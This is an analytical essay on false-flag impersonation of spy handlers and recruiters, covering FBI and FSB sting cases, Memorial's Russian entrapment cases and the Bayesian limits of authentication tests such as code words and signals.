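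The FBI had already approached Mohamud using a different persona. From November 2009 until no later than May 2010, a contractor emailed him as Bill Smith, an isolated Muslim in Idaho who wanted advice on joining "the fight". Mohamud gave him general advice, including a warning about spies, but never openly encouraged violence. He may have gone much further with Youssef because Youssef offered guidance, whereas Smith asked for it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two operations also differed in timing and in how hard the agents pushed.

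### Fake addresses for the Freedom of Russia Legion

In the American cases, the impersonators had to find their recruits. A service can also obtain a volunteer's letter from the government he sent it to, as the FBI did with Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer. Or it can set up a copy of the address that volunteers are looking for and wait for them to make contact, as the FSB appears to have done for volunteers seeking the Freedom of Russia Legion.

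The Legion is a unit of Russian citizens in the Ukrainian army. Russia's Supreme Court designated it a terrorist organisation in March 2023, and a Russian can get 10 to 20 years in prison just for exchanging messages with it. The authorities also block its website, so anyone who wants to reach it has to look for a way around the block.

Mediazona's *Phishing sites collect data posing as the “Freedom of Russia” Legion* (2024) reports that Artem Tamoyan, a web developer in the Netherlands, noticed copies of the Legion's site in August 2024. He eventually found about two dozen, with the same design and text at addresses that differed from the original by a character or two. The copies collected only information about people who wanted to contact the Legion, whereas ordinary phishing sites try to get bank details. The Legion told Tamoyan that it had not made them. Hosting companies usually removed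 a copy as soon as he reported it, and then another one appeared.

Fake Telegram bots also impersonated the Legion. According to Memorial's *Fraudsters from the FSB* (2025), the Russian news outlet SOTA studied about ten of them in May 2023. The bots asked applicants for passport and military ID details, home address and workplace before putting them in touch with a recruiter. SOTA's journalists sent in completed questionnaires containing a program that recorded the internet address of whoever opened them. The addresses led to St Petersburg, Yekaterinburg and an American VPN. The real Legion told SOTA that it had one bot, which did not collect personal data.

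The evidence that Russian services ran the websites is circumstantial. Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, put the copies at the top of its results, while Google did not. This might be because the real site was blocked, so Tamoyan also searched for I Want to Live, a Ukrainian project that helps Russian soldiers surrender. Russians could still open some of the project's real mirror sites, yet Yandex's top result was a fake that differed from the original only in where the contact button led.

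Tamoyan concluded that Yandex employees had probably raised the fake sites in the search results by hand. An outsider skilled in manipulating search results might have done it, but would still have needed a reason to keep replacing sites that made no money, and the security services had an obvious one. Tamoyan also learned that the sites' hosting provider, Stark Industries, had links to pro-Russian hackers, though this is weaker evidence because a provider can have many kinds of customers.

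A careful visitor could have avoided the fakes by checking the Legion's Wikipedia page, which listed its one active site. That site gave a single bot for people who wanted to join. The case file of Arseny Turbin, a 16-year-old sentenced to five years for posting leaflets, refers to a different bot. The check takes a minute, but only someone who already suspects there are fakes is likely to make it.

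### Memorial's 33 cases

Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, examined 33 prosecutions connected with the war in Ukraine in which it thought entrapment very likely. About half of them mention the Legion. In probably the most common pattern, someone who thinks he is writing to the Legion is actually writing to the FSB. He fills in a questionnaire, carries out a few tasks and plans to leave Russia to join the Legion, and the FSB then arrests him.

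Memorial chose the cases because they were the most illustrative, so they cannot show how common the practice is. Its estimate that the total runs into the hundreds is less reliable than its accounts of individual cases, because the estimate depends on Memorial's opinion that most of the terrorist attacks Russian authorities say they have prevented began with entrapment.

Mikhail Balabanov's case is the closest to a pure intercepted approach. In November 2022 the 20-year-old from Kazan, afraid of being mobilised, rang a Ukrainian number he had seen in a video about surrendering, but nobody answered. That evening a user called "I Want to Live", whose account showed no phone number, wrote to him on Telegram. Balabanov gave his personal details and said he wanted to leave Russia. The user offered to help in return for assistance, then introduced himself as Ben from Ukrainian military intelligence.

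Memorial suspects that Russian services record calls to such numbers, and it does not rule out that some of the numbers are fake. Either would explain how Ben knew to write to Balabanov. The message must have looked to Balabanov like a returned call.

Some of the tasks that officers set while posing as a handler make little sense except as a way to produce evidence. In 2023, Aleksandr Matkheev, who had a mild intellectual disability and lived in a village in the Irkutsk region, discussed joining the Legion online. FSB officers posing as its representatives asked him for a questionnaire and videos. They also told him what to buy for the journey and to take a train to their own region, Kemerovo, probably to avoid travelling themselves. According to the authorities, his backpack contained two bulletproof vests, a helmet, a night-vision device, Legion insignia and a Ukrainian flag when they arrested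 him. He was sentenced to ten years. A real recruiter would be unlikely to send a volunteer across Russia carrying these items.

Recruits who noticed something wrong sometimes reported it to the impersonator, as Garza did. Anton Galeta, a municipal employee in Perm, realised the FSB was following him. He got pictures of the officers from a security camera and sent them to his contacts in "Ukrainian intelligence". The FSB arrested him the same evening.

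In most cases, Memorial infers from the FSB's behaviour that the contacts were Russian officers. Valentina Tagirova, a Ukrainian evacuee in Samara, was buying acetone and other materials for a man called Platon. A prosecution witness testified that on the evening of 17 April an FSB officer asked him to attend her arrest the next day. At that point, Platon had not yet told her where to leave the materials.

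The court that convicted Ivan Tolpygin, from Oryol, confirmed that his contact, Timur, was taking part in an FSB "operational experiment". Meduza's *FSB agents impersonating Ukrainians online to entrap anti-war Russians* quotes the verdict, which the human rights group First Department had reviewed. The judge wrote that Tolpygin "was unaware" of Timur's role, but the court nevertheless sentenced him to four years for secretly cooperating with a foreign state.

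### Two women and one phone number

Valeria Zotova, a 20-year-old warehouse worker in Yaroslavl, and her mother openly opposed the war. In December 2022 a man who said he was Andrei, an SBU officer in Kyiv, began messaging her on WhatsApp. They discussed the war and flirted a little. Around the same time she made a new friend, Karina, who was taking part in an FSB operation and later testified against her as a secret witness.

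Andrei offered Zotova $2,000 to burn down a village administration building. Karina encouraged her and found a car and driver. Shortly before the attack, Zotova decided to trick Andrei instead by photographing herself outside the building with Molotov cocktails and telling him she had done the job.

This might have worked on a real handler in Kyiv who could judge only by her pictures. But Zotova wrote to Karina about the plan, and on 17 February 2023 officers arrested Zotova in the car outside the building. They found petrol, empty bottles, scraps of cloth and a lighter, which she would have needed whether she planned to take the photographs or start a fire. Her messages to Karina were in the case file, but according to Memorial the court ignored them and sentenced her to six years.

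Veronika Netunaeva worked in the legal department of the city government in Uglich, in the same region, and criticised the war on social media. In the spring of 2023 a man who said he was a Ukrainian soldier called Yakov wrote to her on WhatsApp. He asked whether she knew anyone who would plant explosives under a railway or at the local hydroelectric station. She said no, and added that mining the station was impossible. Yakov then asked for information to help with a drone attack on it. She went there three times while FSB officers recorded her movements. She sent Yakov photographs and coordinates but refused his money.

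Netunaeva told the court that she had suspected entrapment but was not sure and wanted to find out. She also said that the information was useless and publicly available. To find out, she kept talking to Yakov and did some of what he asked, which produced the evidence against her. She too was sentenced to six years.

The two case files connect Andrei and Yakov to the same Ukrainian phone number, so the same person or team probably wrote to both women. This could have been a real Ukrainian recruiter using one number to look for helpers in one region, but the dates make that less likely. Yakov first wrote to Netunaeva at least six weeks after Zotova's arrest, and a professional in Kyiv is unlikely to have kept using a number that the FSB already had in a case file.

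The FSB's lack of curiosity is also hard to explain if Yakov was real. Neither the investigators nor the courts tried to find out who owned the number. Yakov had promised to tell Netunaeva when the drones would attack, but the FSB arrested her without waiting for the date.

In both cases the stranger wrote first, so the women are closer to targets of false-flag recruitment than to volunteers whose message reached the wrong person. Memorial now lists an unsolicited message from a "representative" of Ukraine among its warning signs.

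### Whether the impersonator creates the crime

In *Accused North Texas ISIS sympathizer was instigated by undercover police, lawyer says*, Rivera (2025) reported the main objection to these operations, which Garza's lawyer, Errin Martin, made in court. She argued that the officer had written first, that nothing showed Garza would have acted without him, and that Garza might have been trying to impress him. The prosecutor, Madeleine Case, replied that Garza's two payments and more than two months of messages showed initiative. But the payments and those messages all came after the officer's first message, so they are weaker evidence of prior intent than something Garza had done before it. Prosecutors had better evidence of prior intent against Mohamud, who wrote his articles before the FBI contacted him. To defeat his entrapment defence, they had to prove either that he was already predisposed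 to commit the crime or that the agents had not induced him. Owens and his colleagues upheld the conviction, largely because Mohamud had never shown any reluctance, though Owens called the defence "supportable". The trial judge thought that the agents' praise and religious appeals had come close to entrapment, and gave him 30 years when prosecutors wanted 40. Russian law forbids officers to incite crimes, but according to Memorial, no court has acquitted anyone in cases like those it studied.

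### The FSB's bot in Sverdlovsk

In November 2025, advertisements promising easy money led people in Russia's Sverdlovsk region to an anonymous Telegram bot, which offered them illegal work without spending long gaining their trust. The regional FSB later called the project a "social experiment", and its spokesperson, Elena Dokuchaeva, gave the results on local television. Meduza's *The FSB ran ads offering Russians quick cash to commit sabotage* reports her figures.

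About 28,000 people saw the advertisements, and 176 of them opened the bot and pressed "start". Forty left when they learned the income would not be entirely legal. The bot then offered courier work for about $600 to $750, or sabotage for up to $37,000, and another 56 left. A further 70 dropped out at points Dokuchaeva did not specify, and the remaining ten reached the end.

Unlike the published cases of false-flag recruitment, these figures include the people who refused. About one viewer in 160 started the conversation, and one in 2,800 finished it. That share is small, but a bot can hold many conversations at once, and an intelligence service may be satisfied with ten names from one set of advertisements.

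It is much harder to say what the ten would have done. Dokuchaeva described them as potentially ready to carry out any task for money, including sabotage, but she did not say how many had chosen sabotage over courier work. Some may have been curious or joking, and someone who presses buttons in a chat may not be willing to set fire to a railway relay box. The experiment is also weak evidence about impersonation, because Meduza does not name any group that the bot claimed to represent. At most, it suggests that a few people will go quite far in such a chat without knowing who would be paying them.

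Accounts of the project differ too. Dokuchaeva said the project found the ten people in three hours. The Telegram channel Antiterror Ural had earlier described the project as its own, and said it ran for a week with a local news outlet and the FSB's support. The channel said it had passed information on the ten to law enforcement. It is unclear what happened to them after that.

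## Taking over an operative who already has a handler

An operative who already works for a secret service can compare an impersonator with his real handler, unlike someone who opens a Telegram bot in search of easy money and has no earlier employer. He remembers how his handler talks, where they meet and what each has promised, and he may be able to ask the handler whether a stranger is genuine. So the impersonator has to know something about the relationship, give a reason for the change of contact and keep the real handler from interfering.

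As far as the records show, none of the impersonators used by the FBI and the British services pretended to be the person the operative had dealt with before, which would have been the hardest version of this task. They posed as a colleague, a successor or a commander, so they did not have to copy a familiar voice or style.

### Anna Chapman and Mikhail Semenko

On 26 June 2010 the FBI attempted two takeovers, one in New York and one in Washington. FBI agent Amit Kachhia-Patel described them in a complaint he swore the next day, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anna Chapman, and Mikhail Semenko*. Chapman and Semenko belonged to a network of Russian agents in the United States that took direction from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Both communicated with Russian officials through paired laptops. One laptop created a private wireless network that only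 the other could join, so an agent in a café could exchange files with an official in a passing van.

The FBI had seen Chapman near the same official on about ten Wednesdays since January, and had detected their computers connecting. On the Saturday morning an undercover agent phoned her and said in Russian that he urgently needed to give her something. She asked to wait until the next day, then called back and offered to return from Connecticut. They met in a Manhattan coffee shop at about half past four.

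He asked how she was, and she replied that everything was fine "apart from connection", meaning the laptops. She told him she needed more information about him before she could talk. He said his name was Roman and that he worked in the same department as her, but at the consulate, which anyone could have said. He was more convincing when he told her that the matter could not wait for "your Wednesdays" and that he knew she was going back to Moscow in two weeks. He offered to have the consulate look at her faulty laptop, and she handed it over.

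Roman then gave her a forged passport to deliver the next morning to a woman who, he said, was another Russian agent. Chapman was to hold a magazine. The woman would ask whether they had met in California the previous summer, and Chapman would answer that she thought it was the Hamptons. The FBI had invented this exchange for a handover it was staging. Like Garza's "green bird", the exchange could not help her find out who Roman was.

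Chapman repeated the instructions and asked whether he was sure nobody was watching. About an hour after the meeting, surveillance agents followed her through shops in Brooklyn, where she bought a mobile phone in the name of Irine Kutsov of "99 Fake Street". She threw away the unopened charger and the packaging from two calling cards that could be used for international calls. She apparently wanted the phone for only a short time, perhaps to ask someone in Russia about Roman, though Kachhia-Patel did not record any call. The next morning she did not appear for the handover.

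The FBI's impersonator began by phoning Semenko and using a genuine recognition phrase. He asked whether they could have met in Beijing in 2004, and Semenko gave the expected answer, that he believed it was in Harbin. They repeated the exchange that evening on a Washington street corner. The complaint does not explain how the FBI knew the phrase, but the bureau had investigated the network for years and had decrypted at least one message from Moscow to other members.

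The two men then talked on a park bench for half an hour. The impersonator said he thought Semenko's last laptop session, on 5 June, had failed. Semenko corrected him, saying he had received his files and been "totally happy". The mistake did no harm, because a real colleague could easily have made it. Semenko went on to explain how he prepared his computer, who had trained him and that he would erase the hard drive if anything went wrong. He had gone to the corner where they met even though, as he mentioned, nobody had ever approved it and his only agreed emergency meeting place was the Russian consulate in New York.

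The impersonator gave him $5,000 in an envelope inside a folded newspaper and told him to leave it under a bridge in a park in Arlington the next morning. Hidden cameras filmed him doing so at 11:06.

Semenko heard the right phrase and obeyed, whereas Chapman heard only facts about her routine and became suspicious. But she might have hesitated even if Roman had known a genuine phrase, because he asked much more of her than was asked of Semenko. Semenko's errand was the sort of thing an agent might expect, and he could do it alone. Chapman was supposed to carry a forged passport to a stranger in public, which Roman himself called "the next step" after months of exchanging files at a distance.

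In both cases the real handlers were free and still in touch with their agents, so the FBI relied on speed. Chapman told Roman that her next laptop session was "next Wednesday", and both errands were for the following morning. Russian officials therefore had little chance to contradict the impersonators unless one of the agents contacted them. Even in the less successful operation, the FBI got Chapman's laptop before she had time to check.

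### Manuel Rocha and his friends in Havana

A long silence from the real handler gives an impersonator much more time. Manuel Rocha, a retired American diplomat, had been a National Security Council official with responsibility for Cuba and then ambassador to Bolivia. The FBI had received information that he was a Cuban agent. On 15 November 2022, one of its undercover employees wrote to him on WhatsApp, calling himself Miguel and saying he had a message "from your friends in Havana". Rocha replied that he did not understand, but that Miguel could call.

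FBI agent Michael Haley describes the telephone call in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Victor Manuel Rocha* (2023). Miguel said he had orders to contact Rocha and knew that Rocha had been a great friend "since your time in Chile". He mentioned problems on the island and at the Cuban embassy in Santo Domingo, which he said were too delicate to discuss except in person. They agreed to meet outside a Miami church the next morning.

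Rocha took a roundabout route and stopped to watch the meeting place from a distance. He then led Miguel to a food court, explaining that nobody he knew was likely to see him there. These precautions might have exposed someone following him, but they could not protect him from the man he had come to meet. Miguel introduced himself as Rocha's new contact, and Rocha began to describe his work for Cuba, which he said had lasted almost 40 years.

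Rocha had noticed a mistake. He told Miguel that Cuban agents never said "Havana", only "the Island". He had wondered whether a traitor had talked to American counterintelligence and, if so, why the Americans would use that word. But the mention of Chile had "inspired trust", and he carried on even though he saw that a traitor might know about Chile too. Travel records confirm that Rocha lived in Chile in about 1973, so any investigator who looked up his past could have found part of what reassured him.

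Several things may explain why an agent of four decades accepted so little proof. Rocha's last contact with Cuban intelligence had been on a trip in "2016 or 2017", and he had orders to lead a normal life. After such a gap, it was natural for a new and younger man to appear, and Rocha had no recent instructions that Miguel could get wrong. Checking would probably have meant contacting Cuba or travelling there, with some risk of exposing himself if Miguel was genuine. Rocha also plainly enjoyed the conversation. He called what they had done "more than a grand slam", and said he was proud to see people like Miguel carrying on the work. He had hidden his main achievement for most of his life, and may not have looked very hard for reasons to stop talking about it.

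Miguel and Rocha agreed to use a Colombian banknote as a recognition signal at their next meeting, and Rocha produced one when they met in February 2023. The signal could not help Rocha verify who Miguel was, because Miguel had helped to arrange it.

At that second meeting, Miguel told Rocha that Cuban intelligence wanted to be sure he was still a comrade. "But of course," Rocha said. When Miguel asked again in June whether he was still with them, Rocha was furious and said it was like questioning his manhood. The question helped the FBI because it made Rocha defend his own loyalty when he had good reason to doubt Miguel's. The FBI's analysts had planned to put Theresa Squillacote in a similar position by having her bring the forged letter from Kasrils to the hotel.

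Miguel drew many admissions from Rocha but no new espionage. When he asked about working together again, Rocha answered that he would propose something himself if he had access to worthwhile information. They arranged a fourth meeting for 8 December. On 1 December, State Department security agents interviewed Rocha, who denied ever meeting a man who fit Miguel's description. When they showed him a photograph of himself with Miguel, he said that the man had approached him once.

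### Dimitry Droujinsky, the FBI's Russian

The FBI had been reactivating old spies this way for decades. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, it usually had Dimitry Droujinsky, a Russian speaker born in Palestine, play the Soviet officer. He told David Wise in Smithsonian magazine's *The FBI's Fake Russian Agent Reveals His Secrets* (2016) that he had worked on 45 or 50 such cases and sent about half of the spies to prison.

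Many of his targets had only just telephoned the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, so he was intercepting an approach. He told them not to contact the embassy again because he handled these matters. This kept them away from the real service, and it must have sounded like good security advice to a nervous volunteer.

Droujinsky's takeovers involved people who had already spied. James Hall, a US Army warrant officer, had sold secrets to both the Soviets and East Germany. Hall's real East German interpreter had since offered his services to the West. In December 1988, at a hotel in Savannah, Georgia, the interpreter introduced Droujinsky to Hall as a KGB man called Vladimir, then left the room. An introduction from someone Hall had worked with was better evidence of Vladimir's identity than any recognition phrase, but it misled Hall because the interpreter had changed sides.

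Droujinsky told Hall that the East Germans were probably withholding some of his material from Moscow, and that Moscow thought they paid him too little. The story explained why Hall was meeting a Russian and gave him a reason not to tell the East Germans about it. Hall exchanged three secret documents for the $60,000 in the room, and agents arrested him in the car park.

Robert Lipka was much harder to convince. He had sold documents to the KGB in the mid-1960s as a young clerk at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. When Droujinsky telephoned him in 1993, posing as Sergei Nikitin, Lipka had not spied for many years. Droujinsky told him that the GRU, Russian military intelligence, had taken over his file from the KGB, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-GI Charged as Soviet Spy in Cold War Era*. The transfer was a plausible reason for a new officer to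 be calling and for him not to know everything.

Lipka mentioned playing chess with his handler in a New York park, and was astonished that his visitor, Droujinsky, had never heard of it. He demanded that Droujinsky tell him the code word Lipka had been given. Droujinsky said the files were in Moscow. Lipka wrote an R followed by a few dashes in the dust on his dashboard, and said he would not talk until Droujinsky could complete the word. At their next meeting Droujinsky asked whether "rook" meant anything to him. Lipka recognized the word and was visibly relieved.

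Droujinsky told Wise that he had guessed the word from the conversation about chess. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Long Arm of the Law Nabs Suspected Spy* reports that a cooperating witness told the FBI Lipka had given his code word as "Rook". If the witness spoke before that second meeting, Droujinsky didn't need to guess. Otherwise, he passed Lipka's only test with a guess, helped by two clues from Lipka.

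Lipka had a motive to believe his visitor, because he thought the KGB had paid him too little and the visitor might make up the difference. The FBI gave him $10,000 over several months, according to DVIDS's *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)*. Half of this may have been the $5,000 he asked for in exchange for old classified documents, which he never produced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Says Lipka Spied 'Strictly for Money'*. He pleaded guilty after his arrest in 1996 and received 18 years.

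Droujinsky said that he never carried false KGB credentials and that nobody asked him to prove his identity, though Lipka came close. He told Wise that his targets talked because "spies are very lonely" and, once they believed in him, they finally had someone to confide in. That fits both Rocha and George Trofimoff, a retired US Army employee who had supplied the KGB for 25 years. Trofimoff agreed to meet Droujinsky only after many telephone calls, then talked for six hours. But Trofimoff was also deeply in debt and bagging groceries for a living, so his need for money also worked in Droujinsky's favour.

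### Two contacts killed in Syria

Rocha's and Lipka's old services could in principle have got in touch again, but in two other cases the handlers were dead. Air strikes in Syria in 2017 killed two British members of Islamic State who had been encouraging young people in England to carry out attacks, and undercover officers afterwards dealt with the young people. The officers didn't quite take the dead men's places with either Naa'imur Rahman or Safaa Boular, though news reports make it sound that way.

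Rahman's contact was his uncle, Musadikur Rohaman, who had gone to Syria in 2014 and sent him bomb-making instructions. A drone strike killed Rohaman in late June 2017, according to BBC News' *How a plot to kill Theresa May in Downing Street was foiled*. Police found the instructions when they seized Rahman's phone that August over an unrelated allegation.

Rahman then went looking for help online and in early September reached an FBI role-player, as a senior police officer explained in The Independent's *Isis fanatic who planned to bomb Downing Street and behead Theresa May*. No officer had written to him as his uncle's successor. The role-player introduced him to one from MI5, who introduced him to undercover police in London. In November one of the undercover officers, "Shaq", gave him a jacket and a rucksack containing fake explosives, and armed police arrested him minutes later. The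 judge set a minimum term of 30 years.

Rahman had already lost his handler, his uncle, when his approach was intercepted. Their relationship still mattered. Rahman told the court that he believed the men online were his uncle's comrades and had invented schemes to impress them. If that is true, he made the connection with his uncle himself, and the role-players gained some of the dead man's authority without having to prove that they knew him. Rahman and a friend had discussed their fear of spies, but each new person was introduced by the last, and Rahman never met anyone outside the chain.

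Boular's case is closer to a takeover. She was 16 when Naweed Hussain, an Islamic State fighter from Coventry, began courting her online in 2016. They planned for her to join him in Raqqa. After the authorities took away her passport, he encouraged her to attack a target in Britain instead. Hussain died on 4 April 2017. According to the South China Morning Post's *How a London teenager plotted attacks with an all-female terrorist cell*, an officer posing as his commander told Boular of his death, and she told the officer about a plan to attack the British Museum. *Britain's youngest female terror plotter guilty over Westminster knife plan* (2018), in the Jersey Evening Post, also says that the supposed commander told her Hussain was dead.

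Officers were already in contact with Safaa Boular before she lost her handler, Hussain, although these accounts describe a false commander taking his place after his death. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Rizlaine Boular, Safaa Boular* (2019), Lord Justice Holroyde found that while Hussain was alive, he and Boular had been planning an attack online with several other people, and neither knew that these people were members of the security services. After Hussain died, Boular went on planning with them.

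This makes the takeover much easier to understand. Hussain had already accepted the officers as allies, which was a strong recommendation to Boular, so they did not have to approach her as strangers with a story about him after his death. They had also been able to observe how the couple talked and what they wanted. Once Hussain died, nobody was left who might have noticed something wrong. Boular, grieving, wrote to someone she thought was an Islamic State member that his help was "needed desperately". She had even less reason than Rahman to ask who he was.

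At her appeal, Boular's lawyers argued that the museum attack would never have happened because her accomplices worked for the state. Holroyde and his colleagues held that her culpability depended on what she was planning to do, regardless of who was monitoring her. But they reduced her minimum term from 13 years to 11 because she was so young and so many people had set out to indoctrinate her.

### Brian Kelley shuts the door

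In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy in American intelligence, and its main suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. It sent a man to his house to pose as a Russian intelligence officer. The man said he came "from your friends", that they were concerned, and that someone would meet Kelley at a metro station the next evening with a passport to get him out of the country. Kelley shut the door in his face, according to Earley, a writer on espionage who knew him.

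Kelley was innocent. The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who lived in the same neighbourhood. But Kelley's refusal did not clear him, and it could hardly have done so, because careful spies also turn such strangers away. Suppose investigators think a suspect is four times as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that 95% of innocent people would refuse the approach but only half of real spies would. The odds of guilt would then fall to about 2 to 1 after a refusal, but rise to 40 to 1 after an acceptance. These figures are invented, but they show why investigators who already believe a suspect is guilty can learn very little from a refusal, even though an acceptance would tell them a lot.

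When Kelley passed a polygraph test, the FBI's investigators took it as proof that he was a skilled spy who could fool the machine. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau sent the Justice Department a report that appeared to seek his prosecution, although some senior FBI managers had serious doubts. Kelley remained under suspicion until the FBI bought a recording of the real spy from a Russian source and its agents recognised Hanssen's voice. He got an apology five months after Hanssen's arrest, and only under pressure from Congress, according to The Washington Times (2011).

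The stranger who came to Kelley's door could not mention a shared secret, because Kelley and the Russians had none. He might also have failed with the real spy, Hanssen, who had refused to tell his Russian handlers who he was. A Russian turning up at his home would have given Hanssen good reason for alarm.

Refusals can also mislead in the other direction. In 1993 Hanssen approached a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage, said that he had spied for the KGB under another name, and tried to hand over a package. The offer was genuine, but the officer refused it, and Russia complained to the US government, apparently believing that the FBI had staged the approach.

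A person who reports an approach gives better evidence of loyalty than one who only declines it. Droujinsky once tested an army lieutenant who was working for the FBI as a double agent against the Soviets. He posed as a KGB officer and gave the man about $2,000. The lieutenant turned in the money and described the whole conversation, and the FBI kept using him for another five years. His report didn't prove he was loyal, since a disloyal man who suspected a test would have done the same.

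### When a takeover works

Most of the successful takeovers came at a time when the operative was unlikely to hear from the real handler. Hussain was dead. Rocha, Lipka and Trofimoff had stopped active work years earlier, and so had Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow until 1992. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant* says that from August 1995 Pitts dealt with people he took for Russian intelligence officers but who were working for the FBI. It calls this a "false flag" operation, though Pitts had already dealt with the service they claimed to represent. Semenko was still active and had a handler nearby, but the FBI needed him to believe its man for less than a day. Hall may also have still been dealing with the East Germans, but agents arrested him as soon as he walked out with the money, so he had no time to tell them about Vladimir.

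The impersonators also had some inside knowledge, though they needed surprisingly little. Miguel had the name of one country, and Semenko's visitor had a phrase and a date. The operative usually supplied the rest once he was satisfied, and sometimes while he was still suspicious, as with Lipka's chess. Partial knowledge is less risky for someone posing as a new colleague than for someone posing as the old handler, who would be expected to remember.

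It also helped if the operative wanted the visitor to be real. Lipka and Trofimoff wanted money, Rocha wanted appreciation and Boular wanted help with an attack. The impersonators mostly asked people to talk, and rarely asked for anything that went against these wishes. Chapman's new contact did ask her to do something unfamiliar and dangerous, and she went away to buy a phone. It is therefore much less certain that an impersonator could get an operative to abandon a plan or turn on a comrade than that he could get him to describe his past.

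These successes are consistent with Begoum's view that unwitting double agents are extremely rare. Such agents have to stay deceived for as long as they are useful, whereas the FBI generally wanted evidence for a trial and could end the deception once it had enough.

Most of what is known about takeovers comes from prosecutions, and a failed takeover seldom produces one. Kelley's refusal became public because the FBI had accused the wrong man. Droujinsky's first target, a sailor in Norfolk, Virginia, twice refused to meet him, and the story came out only because Droujinsky told it almost half a century later. An operative who sees through an impersonator and warns his real handler may leave no public trace. Droujinsky's figures don't provide a failure rate either, because the half of his cases that did not end in prison could include people who refused to meet him, people who met him and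 admitted too little, and loyal double agents like the lieutenant.

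## How an operative can test who is giving the orders

Robert Lipka would not talk to the supposed Russian in his car until the man could complete a code word. Lipka was attempting authentication, which means establishing that someone is who he claims to be. An operative can ask for a shared secret, for something costly such as money, or for an act that only the real organisation could perform. He can also check a message by contacting the handler through a separate channel. He and the handler can sign their messages digitally or agree on duress signals, which show whether a sender is acting under compulsion.

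Any of these tests can work well against one impostor and fail completely against another, depending on what the impostor has got hold of. The operative usually has to guess what that is.

### How much a passed test proves

A test is only as good as the gap between how often the real handler would pass it and how often an impostor would. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much the gap matters. Suppose an operative is 90% sure that his correspondent is genuine, and sets a test that the real handler always passes and impostors pass 5% of the time. If the correspondent passes, the probability that he is genuine becomes

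(0.90 × 1) ÷ (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.90 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%. If impostors always pass as well, the sum is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10), which is still 90%. The operative has learned nothing, however relieved he feels.

A failed test is harder to interpret, because real handlers forget things and lose files. If a real handler passes only 80% of the time, a failure should lower the operative's confidence that the handler is real from 90% to about 65%, which may not be low enough for him to walk away. Dimitry Droujinsky got a second attempt with Lipka by saying that the files were in Moscow, an excuse a real officer might also have given. An impostor with a 5% chance of passing each time has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

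A second test helps only if an impostor who passes the first could still fail it. Suppose the odds that the handler is real start at 9 to 1, the real handler always passes, and an impostor has an independent 5% chance of passing each test. Passing both would raise the odds to 3,600 to 1. But if a single captured file contains the answers to both, the second test adds nothing.

### The keys in Toebbe's parcel

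Jonathan Toebbe, the US Navy engineer who offered secrets to a foreign government, tried almost every kind of test. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), an FBI agent's application for Toebbe's arrest, quotes his messages at length.

On 1 April 2020 Toebbe posted a parcel containing Navy documents, a letter for a foreign country's military intelligence agency and a memory card. The card explained how to reply through ProtonMail, an encrypted email service. Van Tromp did not name the country, but the NZ Herald reported that a senior Brazilian official and others briefed on the case identified it as Brazil. Brazilian officials gave the letter to the FBI's attaché. On 26 December an FBI agent wrote to Toebbe as "Bob", and in February Toebbe answered as "Alice".

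The memory card contained three encryption keys, including a private key for "Bob Burns", an identity Toebbe had created for the buyer. A private key is the half of a key pair that its owner is supposed to keep secret, but Toebbe had sent this one by post. If he meant it to confirm that he was writing to the person who had received his parcel, it did, but that recipient was the FBI.

No shared secret can prove how the other person learned it. He may have opened a letter, arrested the handler or heard the operative let it slip, as Lipka did when he talked about chess. A recognition phrase also becomes less secure each time someone uses it, since an eavesdropper can repeat it. Semenko trusted a stranger who knew his phrase, while Chapman, who heard no phrase, grew suspicious.

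It is safer to use each phrase once, or to ask about something that both people remember and neither wrote down. Toebbe could not ask such a question, because he and his buyer had no shared past, and a real Brazilian officer would have known only what the parcel contained about him.

### The signal in the window

Toebbe was suspicious from the start. In February 2021 the agent offered him a "gift" through a trusted friend in the United States. Toebbe refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency. The agent then proposed a dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves something for another to collect. Toebbe objected that he could not tell whether anyone was watching a place the buyer chose, and that someone might have recorded the banknotes' serial numbers.

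On 9 April he wrote that he had to consider the possibility that an adversary had intercepted his first message and was trying to expose him, which was almost exactly his situation. Such an adversary would want him to go to a place it had chosen. He asked whether there was "some physical signal you can make that proves your identity to me", and suggested a flag on the roof of the country's building in Washington over the Memorial Day weekend.

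Toebbe's best test was to ask for a signal on Brazilian property. Someone who had stolen his parcel from the post could write friendly emails and send money, but would have great difficulty putting a signal there. The agent agreed and made the same argument, that an adversary did not control the area where the signal would appear. The signal was on display on 29 and 30 May. On 31 May Toebbe confirmed that he had seen it, and said he now felt comfortable revealing that he lived near Baltimore.

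The NZ Herald reports that the signal to Toebbe was in a window of a Brazilian government building and that the FBI could not have arranged it without Brazilian cooperation. An impostor with Brazil's help would pass this test practically every time, so it could not help Toebbe distinguish him from a genuine buyer. The signal would have been good evidence if the only alternative to a genuine buyer had been a thief without help from the Brazilian government. If such a thief could have arranged it one time in 100, seeing it should have raised Toebbe's confidence that the buyer was genuine from 90% to about 99.9%.

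Toebbe had thought about interception but apparently not about the possibility that the Brazilians would turn him in. The signal was good evidence that Brazil was involved, but he took it to mean that Brazil was on his side. No other official act would have been a better test, since the FBI could have asked the same officials to perform it.

His choice of country made this more likely. According to the NZ Herald, he seems to have thought it morally wrong to sell to Russia or China, so he looked for a rich country that was not hostile to the United States and was eager to build nuclear submarines. But a country on good terms with the United States had good reasons to report him. The senior Brazilian official mentioned the friendly relations between Brazil's intelligence service and the CIA.

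### What money can prove

A costly signal is convincing if it is harder for an impostor to send than for the real handler. Toebbe thought $100,000 would be enough to show that he was not dealing with "an unwelcome third party". The FBI offered $10,000 as a sign of good faith and paid it on 10 June, after he had seen the signal. On 26 June he left a memory card inside half a peanut butter sandwich at a dead drop in West Virginia, and the FBI paid him another $20,000.

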